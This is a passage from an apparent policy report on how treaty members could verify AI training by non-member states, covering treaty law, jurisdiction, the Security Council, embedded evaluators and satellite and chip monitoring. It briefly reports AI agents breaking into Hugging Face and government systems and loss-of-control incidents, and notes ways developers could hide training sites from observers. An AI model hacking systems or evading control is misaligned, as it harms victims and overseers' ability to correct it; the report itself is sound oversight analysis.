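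A state can accept part of a treaty without joining it. Under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an obligation binds a non-member if the members intended it to and the non-member expressly accepts it in writing. Article 37 normally prevents the non-member from dropping the obligation later without the members' consent. The United States could therefore stay out of an AI treaty and still commit itself to reporting serious incidents. Under Article 36, members can also offer a non-member a right, and a state that uses the right must observe its conditions. For instance, members could give the United States access to their incident reports if it contributed its own. Diplomats who cannot persuade a state to join can therefore seek a smaller commitment, though this does not help with a government that wants nothing from the members.

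Article 38 also leaves room for a treaty rule to become binding on outsiders as custom. For this to happen, states must follow the rule widely and consistently, and do so because they believe the law requires it. In 1969, the International Court of Justice rejected such a claim by Denmark and the Netherlands, which wanted to divide the North Sea bed by a rule from a convention that West Germany had signed but not ratified. The court accepted that a treaty rule might become custom quite quickly, but only if the states it especially affected took part in the practice. For large training runs, those states are the United States and China.

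A state that objects consistently while a custom is forming is generally exempt from it as well. When 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, the United States, Britain and France immediately declared that they would not accept it as a contribution to customary law. If the leading developer's home state stayed out of an AI treaty, it would probably make a similar declaration. Custom also suits general duties better than technical ones. States might come to regard warning each other about an escaped model as a legal duty, but a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP seems unlikely to become custom if members have to lower it every year or two.

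### Making rules and enforcing them abroad

International lawyers distinguish the power to make rules about conduct from the power to enforce them. In the classic case, the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas in August 1926, killing eight people aboard it. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish authorities arrested and convicted the French officer on watch at the time. France objected that Turkey could not apply its criminal law to a Frenchman on a French ship. The Permanent Court of International Justice decided for Turkey in 1927, by its president's casting vote. The judges held that states had wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad, but could not exercise power on another state's territory without permission. Turkey could try the officer because he had come ashore in Turkey.

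Lawyers have narrowed the first half of that ruling since 1927, and a state now usually needs a recognised link to the conduct it wants to regulate. Suppose a company in a non-member state trains a model over 100 days, using 24,000 chips at home and 5,000 rented in a member state. It later sells access to the model to customers in another member state. By the calculation in the previous section, the whole run uses about 10²⁶ FLOP.

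The member that hosts the rented chips has the strongest claim to authority, because part of the run takes place on its territory. The rented chips perform only about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss them if it applied only to work inside the country. The host's law should therefore cover any large run that takes place partly on its territory and require the company to declare the whole run. The host could send inspectors into the data centre and order the operator to switch off the chips. It could also demand records that the company keeps in its home state, but it could not send anyone to collect them, and the home state may forbid the company to hand them over. China's Data Security Law, for example, bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement authorities without official approval. If the company gave up the rented chips,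 it could finish the same run at home in about 121 days, so the host could delay this run by only three weeks.

Nationality as a basis for jurisdiction mainly helps the developer's home state, which may regulate its own company anywhere in the world. A member state can use it to regulate its own citizens and any subsidiary the company has set up under that member's law. It could bar its citizens from working on undeclared training runs abroad, much as the United States barred Americans in October 2022 from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. Such a ban might hurt a developer that depends on foreign researchers, but it would not give inspectors access.

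A state may also regulate foreign conduct that has substantial and foreseeable effects on its territory. American courts began applying this principle to foreign cartels in 1945, and European courts later accepted a similar test. The principle gives a state a good claim to regulate a model sold to customers on its territory, and the EU's AI Act works largely in this way. The state's claim to regulate the training run is weaker, because training has little effect abroad until somebody uses the model.

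Recent incidents make that last point less certain. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described how OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Admissions of similar cases followed, including the hacking of an Australian government website. Australia could apply its computer crime law to such a break-in wherever the model was running. It could then argue that it has an interest in how companies contain models during training and testing. But it would be arguing this after the damage was done, and it still could not inspect an American laboratory.

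Finally, a state may punish foreigners for some acts abroad that threaten its security, such as espionage or counterfeiting its currency. A member could argue that training a model able to attack its power grid belongs on that list. Few governments would want to accept this argument, since it would also let every country regulate everyone else's weapons research. A member also could not rely on the power all states have to try people for piracy and genocide, because no treaty or court puts large training runs in the same category as those crimes.

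All of this assumes the developer is a company. If a government trains the model itself, its immunity generally prevents foreign courts from judging it for acts of state. Members could still control what happens in their own data centres and markets.

### The Security Council

The UN Security Council can override a state's refusal, because every UN member has agreed in the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. When the Council finds a threat to peace, it can impose obligations on one country or on all of them. In 1991, it required Iraq to admit inspectors to any site they chose in the search for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years, but they found and destroyed much of what it had hidden. This is the clearest precedent for compulsory inspection, but Iraq had just lost the Gulf War to a coalition led by the United States,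 the Council's strongest permanent member.

Resolution 1540 of 2004 is closer to a general law. Governments had recently uncovered the network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, which had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The Council ordered all states to prohibit non-state actors from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and to control related materials, including their storage and export. No state had to sign or ratify anything. Several governments complained that fifteen countries were legislating for the rest of the world, but the Council adopted the text unanimously. The resolution also created a committee that receives national reports but has no right to carry out inspections or impose penalties.

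A UN Security Council resolution on AI, similar to Resolution 1540, could require every state to register large clusters of chips and license the biggest training runs. Its drafters would have to avoid copying Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor as one that does not act under the lawful authority of any state. Under that definition, a company with a licence from its own government would fall outside any ban that applies to non-state actors.

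The larger obstacle is the veto. A Security Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes recommending a peaceful settlement, but it can vote on binding measures. The United States or China could therefore veto a binding resolution about its own companies. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, can recommend inspections but cannot impose them on a state.

The Council could still be useful for AI. The nuclear powers could support Resolution 1540 because it did not restrict their own arsenals. The United States and China might likewise agree to stop a dangerous project in a third country, or to prevent companies from moving to states with no rules. The Council is therefore a plausible source of authority over a weak outsider. It is a plausible source of authority over a strong outsider only if that outsider consents, and one willing to consent could join the treaty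 instead.

### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court is the most ambitious attempt so far to exercise authority over people from states that have not joined. It tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and, within narrower limits, aggression. For the first three crimes, its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, gives it jurisdiction when the accused is a national of a member state or the crime took place on a member's territory. The court therefore has jurisdiction over an American soldier who commits a war crime in a member state, although the United States has never ratified the Statute.

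Supporters of the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over citizens of non-member states justify it as delegation. A member state could try a foreign soldier for a crime committed on its territory, so it can pass that power to the court. The United States replies that a state's power to try a foreigner does not include the power to hand him to a court his own country has rejected, especially if he was carrying out official policy. The delegation argument is stronger when the crime itself crosses a border. Myanmar is not a member, but in 2019 the court's judges authorised an investigation into the deportation of Rohingya people to Bangladesh, because Bangladesh is a member and the victims' crossing ended there.

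Members of an AI treaty could borrow this reasoning by making it an offence to offer a model on their territory if it came from an undeclared training run, even one that took place entirely abroad. They could then let the verification body investigate on behalf of all of them. But its inspectors would need access to machines and records that remain in the developer's home country, while a criminal court needs only custody of the accused, who may travel abroad.

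The International Criminal Court depends on its members to arrest people. It issued warrants for two leaders of non-member states, Vladimir Putin in March 2023 and Benjamin Netanyahu in November 2024. Mongolia hosted Putin in September 2024 and Hungary hosted Netanyahu in April 2025. Neither country made the arrest, although both were members at the time.

The United States acted early to shield its citizens from the International Criminal Court. A 2002 law authorised the president to use all necessary means to free Americans in the Court's custody. The United States also negotiated agreements in which more than 100 states, including many members of the Court, promised not to surrender Americans to it. These agreements relied on Article 98 of the Rome Statute, which prevents the Court from requesting a surrender that would breach certain other agreements. The United States suspended military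 aid to some members that refused to sign. A powerful non-member of an AI treaty is likely to seek side agreements exempting its companies, one country at a time, so the treaty should forbid members to make them.

In March 2020 the conflict worsened when the Court authorised an investigation that could cover American conduct in Afghanistan. The first Trump administration imposed sanctions on the prosecutor and one of her senior colleagues that September. President Biden lifted them in April 2021, and five months later a new prosecutor, Karim Khan, set aside the American part of the investigation, citing limited resources. Nobody outside his office can say how much the sanctions influenced that decision.

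Trump authorised new sanctions in February 2025, after the warrant for Netanyahu. By the end of that year his administration had imposed them on eleven officials: Khan, both deputy prosecutors and eight judges. The sanctions freeze property in the United States, bar entry to the country and forbid Americans to provide services to those listed. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, said he had lost his accounts with several American companies and had difficulties with banks even in Europe. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Washington was also demanding an amendment to the Rome Statute to rule out any prosecution of Trump and his senior officials, and was threatening to sanction the whole Court if it did not comply.

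The Court's judges have continued to apply its legal theory despite all this, but they have faced considerable personal consequences, and the Court has not put any American on trial. If an AI body claimed authority over American developers on similar grounds, its inspectors could lose the use of their credit cards even if the claim were legally right.

### Consent for single facilities

India, Pakistan and Israel are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but each has agreements with the IAEA that let inspectors check specified reactors, material or equipment. Israel, for example, lets inspectors into the small American-supplied reactor at Soreq but not into Dimona, the centre of its undeclared weapons programme.

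An outsider usually accepts inspection because a supplier insists on it. India was largely cut off from foreign nuclear technology until 2008, when the main exporting countries made an exception for it. In return, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, counting those under construction, under inspection by 2014, but it excluded the other eight and its weapons facilities. Critics correctly said the deal rewarded a country for staying out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it also allowed inspectors to see more than before, as supporters pointed out.

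These agreements create obligations for the sites they cover, and the IAEA could refer a violation to the Security Council. But it reports only on the items under inspection and draws no conclusion about the rest of the country.

The five nuclear powers inside the treaty have a looser arrangement. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian facilities to inspection, partly to answer complaints from West Germany and Japan that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The other four later made similar offers. The United States gives the IAEA a list of eligible sites, which it can later remove from the list, and the Agency selects a few to inspect. Because these five countries may legally have nuclear weapons, inspectors have little to establish. The offers mostly make the system fairer, and they give inspectors practice at advanced plants.

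A government that refuses to join an AI treaty might make a similar offer for some of its data centres. The body could then test its equipment at the most advanced sites and learn how their operators work. But if a country with a million chips listed only half of them, the other half could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about six days.

### Companies that admit outside evaluators

A company can also consent to an examination even if its state has not joined any agreement. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside researchers work inside their companies as "embedded evaluators" and examine their models with access similar to an employee's. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control",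 and that OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

Negotiations over the details proved difficult. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication because they feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information. The Indian Express also reported that existing contracts can bar evaluators from publishing such information without the company's consent.

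On 15 October Anthropic announced terms with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have fewer rights. Those in the lowest of three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

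These terms go further in some respects than anything the IAEA has obtained from a nuclear power, but they serve a different purpose. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the commercially sensitive matters that the company cannot share publicly. A verification body would need those figures to enforce a compute threshold. METR may well see them, but the body could not count on finding them in METR's reports.

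OpenAI announced its own arrangements with METR and three other research organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. According to ITPro, METR will focus on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks. It will examine the model's behaviour and OpenAI's monitoring, but nobody has asked it to confirm the run's size.

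OpenAI promised the evaluators source code, training data and conversations with staff where their work required them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found significant limits on this access. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's account of these limits draws on the published terms. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but concluded that the access fell short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

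OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a term that would be worth copying into any inspection agreement. If OpenAI denies Apollo access to something, readers can at least find out that Apollo did not see it.

Financial ties to developers complicate the evaluators' independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a laboratory should assess it. Inspectors from an international body would not have this conflict if member states paid their salaries.

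### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, and an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. All of them report to an independent committee of the company's board, according to the text in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Neither the public nor the US government has a right to the findings, and foreign governments have no role.

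The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* pointed out, and it leaves open what auditors must test. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* was more exacting. Its author used to negotiate security agreements with companies for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment, and by law those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The author noted that the Accord's signatories merely "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, so no one can ever prove that a company has violated it. The signatories used "will" only when promising to meet regularly and establish standards.

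The administration and the companies added dates on 3 December. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. The dates make inaction easier to notice, but they do not change the Accord's legal status. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted a Semafor report the next day that still called the Accord nonbinding.

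The table compares what each form of partial consent provides.

| Arrangement | Who receives the findings | Who can compel access | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA agreement for a single facility | The IAEA and its board | Nobody by force, but the state has a legal duty to admit inspectors | The board can find non-compliance and go to the Security Council |
| Voluntary offer by a nuclear power | The IAEA | Nobody, if the state removes the site from its list | Usually nothing |
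| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and, after redactions, the public | No public authority under the arrangement | Bad publicity |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI and, to varying degrees, the public | No public authority under the arrangements | Bad publicity; Apollo may explain its limits |
| White House Accord | A committee of the company's board | Nobody | No penalty |

American authorities can compel American companies, but their powers to do so come from ordinary law. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the AI industry and can demand documents. According to ITPro, California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents involving a loss of control. A court can order the company to produce evidence. Foreign governments may learn something from the public filings, but they cannot decide what the investigators ask.

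A verification body could seek its own contract with a willing company. The body would choose the evaluators, receive their findings directly and have a right to the figures needed to apply a compute threshold. The contract would not guarantee access for inspectors, but the company would agree to pay a fixed sum if it refused them and to submit disputes to arbitration. More than 170 countries, including the United States and China, have joined the New York Convention of 1958, under which national courts enforce arbitration awards. The body could therefore pursue the company's assets in many countries, including the regime's member states.

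The home state could still stop the company from fulfilling such a contract, as Washington had prevented American laboratories from sharing models early with Britain's AI Security Institute. Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States. The government could therefore obstruct foreign inspectors by adding model parameters or training code to its control list, and the company would probably have a valid excuse for breaking the contract. A careful drafter would at least require the company to tell the body about any such restriction, as far as the law allowed.

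## Observing an outside developer without its consent

Governments can learn a good deal about a foreign developer without entering its home state. They can photograph its data centres from orbit, follow the trade in chips, read its public filings, talk to former employees and test any model it releases. Diplomats use the term "national technical means" for a state's own ways of observing another from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Outside observation is good at establishing how much computing power a developer has, but it reveals little about how the developer uses it.

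### Buildings, heat and electricity

Large data centres are hard to hide because nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. Analysts look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch usually learns the rough location from news, company statements or permits. It then buys detailed satellite images, counts the cooling units and calculates:

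IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Epoch estimates each cooling unit's capacity from the number and size of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. This method gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling for one Google building in Omaha, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch expects about 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

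Errors can be larger if analysts mistake one kind of equipment for another. Epoch first took the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external cooling, though each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Undiscovered sites are a bigger problem. On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 30 to 79 per cent. The Federation of American Scientists concluded in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that satellite images are much better for following a known site than for finding a new one, since a data hall can look like any other large building.

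A developer that wanted to avoid attention could also build smaller sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) covers sites above roughly 100 megawatts, with a lower threshold outside the United States. The 10²⁶ FLOP run over 100 days in the earlier example needs 29,000 H100 chips, which draw about 40 megawatts including servers and network equipment. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Six such sites would be enough for this run, each drawing about 7 megawatts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways to disguise a larger site, such as building it underground, placing it inside a power plant or pumping its heat into a lake.

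Satellite images provide a useful check on companies' claims. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that an image taken less than three weeks before the announcement showed unfinished foundations, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August.

It is harder to see whether a finished building is in use. For a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) relied on water vapour above the cooling towers, cars parked outside and blurred colours that indicate moving fans. Thermal images can help by showing which parts of a site give off heat. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells them, published one with a resolution of 3.5 metres and said it revealed activity inside a data centre in Texas. The data centre belonged to a bitcoin-mining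 company. The amount of heat does not distinguish mining from training, because both give off the same heat if they use the same power.

Permits and electricity records can reveal a site's planned size before there is much to photograph. An air-quality permit normally lists the number and capacity of backup generators, although some large sites now install far less backup than they would need to keep running. In Memphis, the local utility disclosed that Elon Musk's xAI was receiving 150 megawatts at its first Colossus site and had asked for 150 more. Such records are less helpful when a developer generates its own electricity, and many governments do not publish them. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could obtain another country's grid data through espionage.

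Even with an accurate meter reading, a distant observer could not be sure whether a site was training AI. Training makes power draw rise and fall in a regular pattern, but an observer could detect that pattern only in frequent readings from the site's own supply, and the operator could smooth it out with batteries.

### Chips, money and people

Members can estimate a developer's computing power from its suppliers' sales as well as from its buildings. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) described a database that Epoch built from financial reports and analysts' estimates, because exact sales figures are often unavailable. An "H100 equivalent" is the computing power of one H100 chip. Sales data include chips in buildings that no satellite analyst has identified, but they are little help in locating those chips.

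Estimates are much less reliable for a country that makes its own chips. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis put Huawei's 2025 shipments at 805,000 Ascend chips. In June 2025, a senior US export official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000. Part of the difference may come from components Huawei had stockpiled, but a fourfold disagreement would leave a verification body unsure how many large training runs China could carry out at once.

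Customs records can show a sudden rise in chip imports that known data centres do not explain, and banks can flag unusually large purchases. Nobody has established either method's error rate in finding AI projects. Wasil and colleagues note that a buyer could use shell companies, older chips or domestically made chips.

Only people and intercepted communications are likely to reveal the purpose of a training run while it is under way. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding most of the people who build and maintain the data centres. A verification body could encourage such people to come forward by paying for information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their evidence, and three people shared $83 million after reporting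 Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. A verification body with no power to impose fines would need its members to fund the rewards.

Informants can also be wrong or dishonest. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball invented the mobile biological weapons laboratories that the United States described to the Security Council in February 2003. An informant's claim about a secret training run would need support from another source, such as an image or a chip order. There may also be fewer potential informants as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

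Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers. In principle, they could obtain the training records, which satellites cannot provide. They do not publish their error rates, so other governments cannot judge how often the agencies miss something.

### Tests of released models

Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can measure what it can do. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It downloaded their parameters and ran them on its own machines, so it needed no help from the company or the Chinese government. It found that the DeepSeek models trailed the best American ones, particularly in software and cybersecurity, and were much easier to misuse. Anyone who doubts these results because the centre belongs to a rival government can download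 the same models and repeat the tests.

Tests of the developer's models establish a minimum level of ability, since another tester might get better results with different instructions or tools. They are less reliable when the developer keeps the parameters private and sells access online, because it can then see the testers' questions, close their accounts or change the model between tests. The public version may also refuse dangerous requests that an internal version would carry out.

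Outsiders can estimate the size of a past training run too, if they know enough about the model. For an ordinary language model, the usual approximation is:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It also reported 2.79 million chip-hours, which is consistent with that total if the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed. An outsider can confirm the parameter count from the downloaded files but must rely on the company's report for the tokens and chip-hours. The calculation also leaves out failed runs and earlier experiments.

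All of this comes too late to prevent a training run, and it misses any model that the developer keeps for itself, as a state project might do with all of its models.

### Estimating the capacity of Colossus 2

The limits are clearer in a case where the public evidence is unusually good. Colossus 2 is a data centre in Memphis that belongs to Musk's SpaceXAI, and Epoch put its IT power at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. Suppose an observer knows only this figure and assumes that the site uses H100 chips, each needing 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers and network:

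946,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts per chip = about 680,000 chips

At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, they would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 4.3 days.

The site actually uses newer chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) cites SpaceX's IPO filing, whose figures add up to about 440,000 chips. Epoch estimates that these have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s. The observer would therefore have counted about 50 per cent too many chips and still underestimated the site's computing power by about 40 per cent. The table shows how much the answer changes with other assumptions.

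| Assumption | Time needed for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation | 4.3 days |
| The same, with true power 1.4 times higher | 3.1 days |
| The same, with true power 1.4 times lower | 6 days |
| The chips in SpaceX's filing, at the same number precision | 2.6 days |
| The chips in SpaceX's filing, using faster 8-bit arithmetic | 1.3 days |
| H100 chips at 20 per cent utilisation, true power 1.4 times lower, only a third of the site available | 36 days |

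Even on the most pessimistic assumptions, the site could exceed the threshold in little more than a month. The conclusion about capacity is therefore fairly safe, but the figure of 946 megawatts depends heavily on SpaceX's own filing, which implies about 830 megawatts for the AI servers. Epoch's usual allowance of 14 per cent for other computing equipment brings the total to 946. The cooling equipment suggested about 850 megawatts and the power supply about 900, so the images mainly confirmed the filing. A private company or a military project would not have to file such a document.

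Power is also an imperfect guide to computing capacity. By November, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had reached 1,037 megawatts, overtaking Colossus 2. But Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 818,000 H100 equivalents, about a quarter less than that of Colossus 2.

The observer cannot determine from any of these figures what the chips are doing. Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, and the machines could be training models, answering customers' questions or doing both. A training run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the threshold, would take only about ten hours less than one of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a satellite observer could not tell them apart.

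The same uncertainty applies in China. Epoch estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus has 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. At 40 per cent utilisation, the campus could still perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia and to use them only for running finished models. The claim about their intended use comes from people familiar with the plan, and DeepSeek could use the chips for training instead without any change visible from above.

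### The test-ban network and North Korea

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has the best record of observing an outsider without its consent. The treaty is not in force because several states that must ratify it have not done so, and North Korea has never signed. The organisation has still completed more than 300 of the 337 facilities planned for its monitoring network, which consists of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The plan includes 170 seismic stations to detect vibrations in the ground, 11 stations to detect sound in the oceans, 60 to detect very low-frequency sound in the air and 80 to sample the air for radioactive material.

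The network recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Only 22 seismic stations detected the first, when the network was far from complete, but more than 100 detected the sixth. The CTBTO publishes magnitudes and leaves it to states to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. The yields in the table therefore come from governments and independent seismologists, and are approximate ranges in thousands of tonnes of TNT.

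| Test | Seismic magnitude | Estimated yield (kilotons) | Radioactive evidence from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | Under 1 | Xenon in Canada two weeks later |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | 2–5 | None |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | 6–16 | Xenon in Japan 55 days later |
| January 2016 | 4.8 | 7–15 | Nothing conclusive |
| September 2016 | 5.1 | 10–25 | Nothing conclusive |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | 100–250 | Nothing conclusive |

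The ranges are wide because the same explosion produces different vibrations in different rock and at different depths. A common formula for hard rock is:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

An error of 0.2 in seismic magnitude changes the estimated yield of a nuclear test by a factor of almost two. Epoch's estimates of a data centre's power are typically off by a smaller factor, 1.4, so greater precision does not explain the test-ban network's success.

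Seismic records could show that the 2009 event was an explosion, but without radioactive gas they could not prove it was nuclear. Few experts doubted that it was, since North Korea had announced the test and a conventional explosion of that size would have needed thousands of tonnes of explosives. The network also could not establish whether the bombs used plutonium or uranium, or confirm North Korea's claim that the 2017 device was a hydrogen bomb. Once the treaty is in force, inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for radioactive traces and signs of underground damage, but only in a member state, so North Korea would have to join.

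A nuclear test is detectable from abroad because it releases its energy almost instantly. The training run in the earlier example, with 29,000 chips drawing 40 megawatts for 100 days, would use as much energy as about 80 kilotons of TNT release, probably more than North Korea's first five tests combined. But that energy would leave the building as warm air or water over more than three months, and no instrument in a neighbouring country would detect it.

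A nuclear test produces effects that ordinary activities do not. Explosions and earthquakes generate different patterns of seismic waves, and nuclear fission releases characteristic mixtures of xenon isotopes. AI training, by contrast, uses the same chips, electricity and cooling as permitted work. The test ban also forbids every nuclear explosion, so one confirmed detection proves a violation, whereas detecting a training run does not prove that it exceeded a compute threshold.

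### Using the findings without enforcement

Observation gives members the most warning while a data centre is under construction. Epoch dated the start of land clearing at Colossus 2 to February 2025 and the first working cluster to October, eight months later. At Horinger the same stages took 20 months. Members could use that time to better protect their hospitals and power grids, or to open talks with the home state before its developer has the extra capacity. Once the chips are running, members could have only a few days' warning of a single training run.

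Knowing who has large data centres also helps establish who was responsible for an event. If a new model attacked a member's computer systems, investigators could begin with the few developers able to train it. But the attacker may have stolen the model, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it, so investigators would still need evidence from the attack itself.

Shared evidence can help members agree on a response. Five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions. North Korea carried out five more tests despite further sanctions. It was poor and isolated, and all five permanent members were willing to punish it, so similar evidence against the United States or China would probably achieve less.

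Public evidence works better when someone has the power to act on it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site when aerial photographs in spring 2025 showed 35. Residents complained, the company began removing turbines, and a satellite image in October showed 12. The photographs were effective because they could be compared with a local permit, but members would have no such limit to compare with images of a non-member's developer.

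Any verification body would also depend on governments that may not want to help. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. They suggest that if the United States and China both joined an agreement, weaker countries could rely on each to watch the other. That would not reassure smaller members much if either stayed outside. Agencies also hold back information to protect their sources. American, British and French intelligence had followed Iran's hidden enrichment plant at Fordow for years before the three governments revealed it in September 2009.

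Governments may also share information because it supports their case. In March 2003 the IAEA found that documents the United States had given it, which described an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, were forgeries. An AI verification body would need analysts who could do the same kind of checking, and at least some evidence of its own.

Commercial satellite images make this monitoring affordable. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $3,000 each, monthly images of all 96 sites in Epoch's database would cost about $3.5 million a year. The body could give every member the original images, as the CTBTO gives its data to all signatories, so small states could check the analysis. It should buy from companies in several countries, because the US government could cut off its access to American images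 if it was studying American data centres. Washington temporarily cut Ukraine's access to American commercial satellite images in March 2025.

If the United States were the outsider, members would lose the help of the world's best-equipped intelligence services. They would still have an unusual amount of public information, since much of what Epoch knows comes from American permits, share filings and newspapers. An unfriendly administration could reduce this by exempting data centres from disclosure rules on national security grounds. Members would still see the buildings but would have to estimate the number of chips inside from the fans and cooling towers.

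## Restricting chips to put pressure on a non-member

Members that know where an outside developer trains its models still have to persuade its home state to admit inspectors. One way is to refuse to sell chips to that state until it agrees. Only a few companies in a few countries make the most advanced AI chips, and a developer that wants to stay ahead has to keep buying them. But those countries may not all belong to the regime, and the chips a developer already has will keep working after deliveries stop.

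### The supply chain and its chokepoints

A chokepoint is a stage of the chip supply chain controlled by so few firms or states that they can deny it to others. The first is design. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and other American companies, such as AMD, Google and Broadcom, design most of the rest outside China. Their engineers use software from Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but does much of its work in the United States. In May 2025 the US government restricted sales of this software to China, then lifted the restrictions in early July as part of a trade deal.

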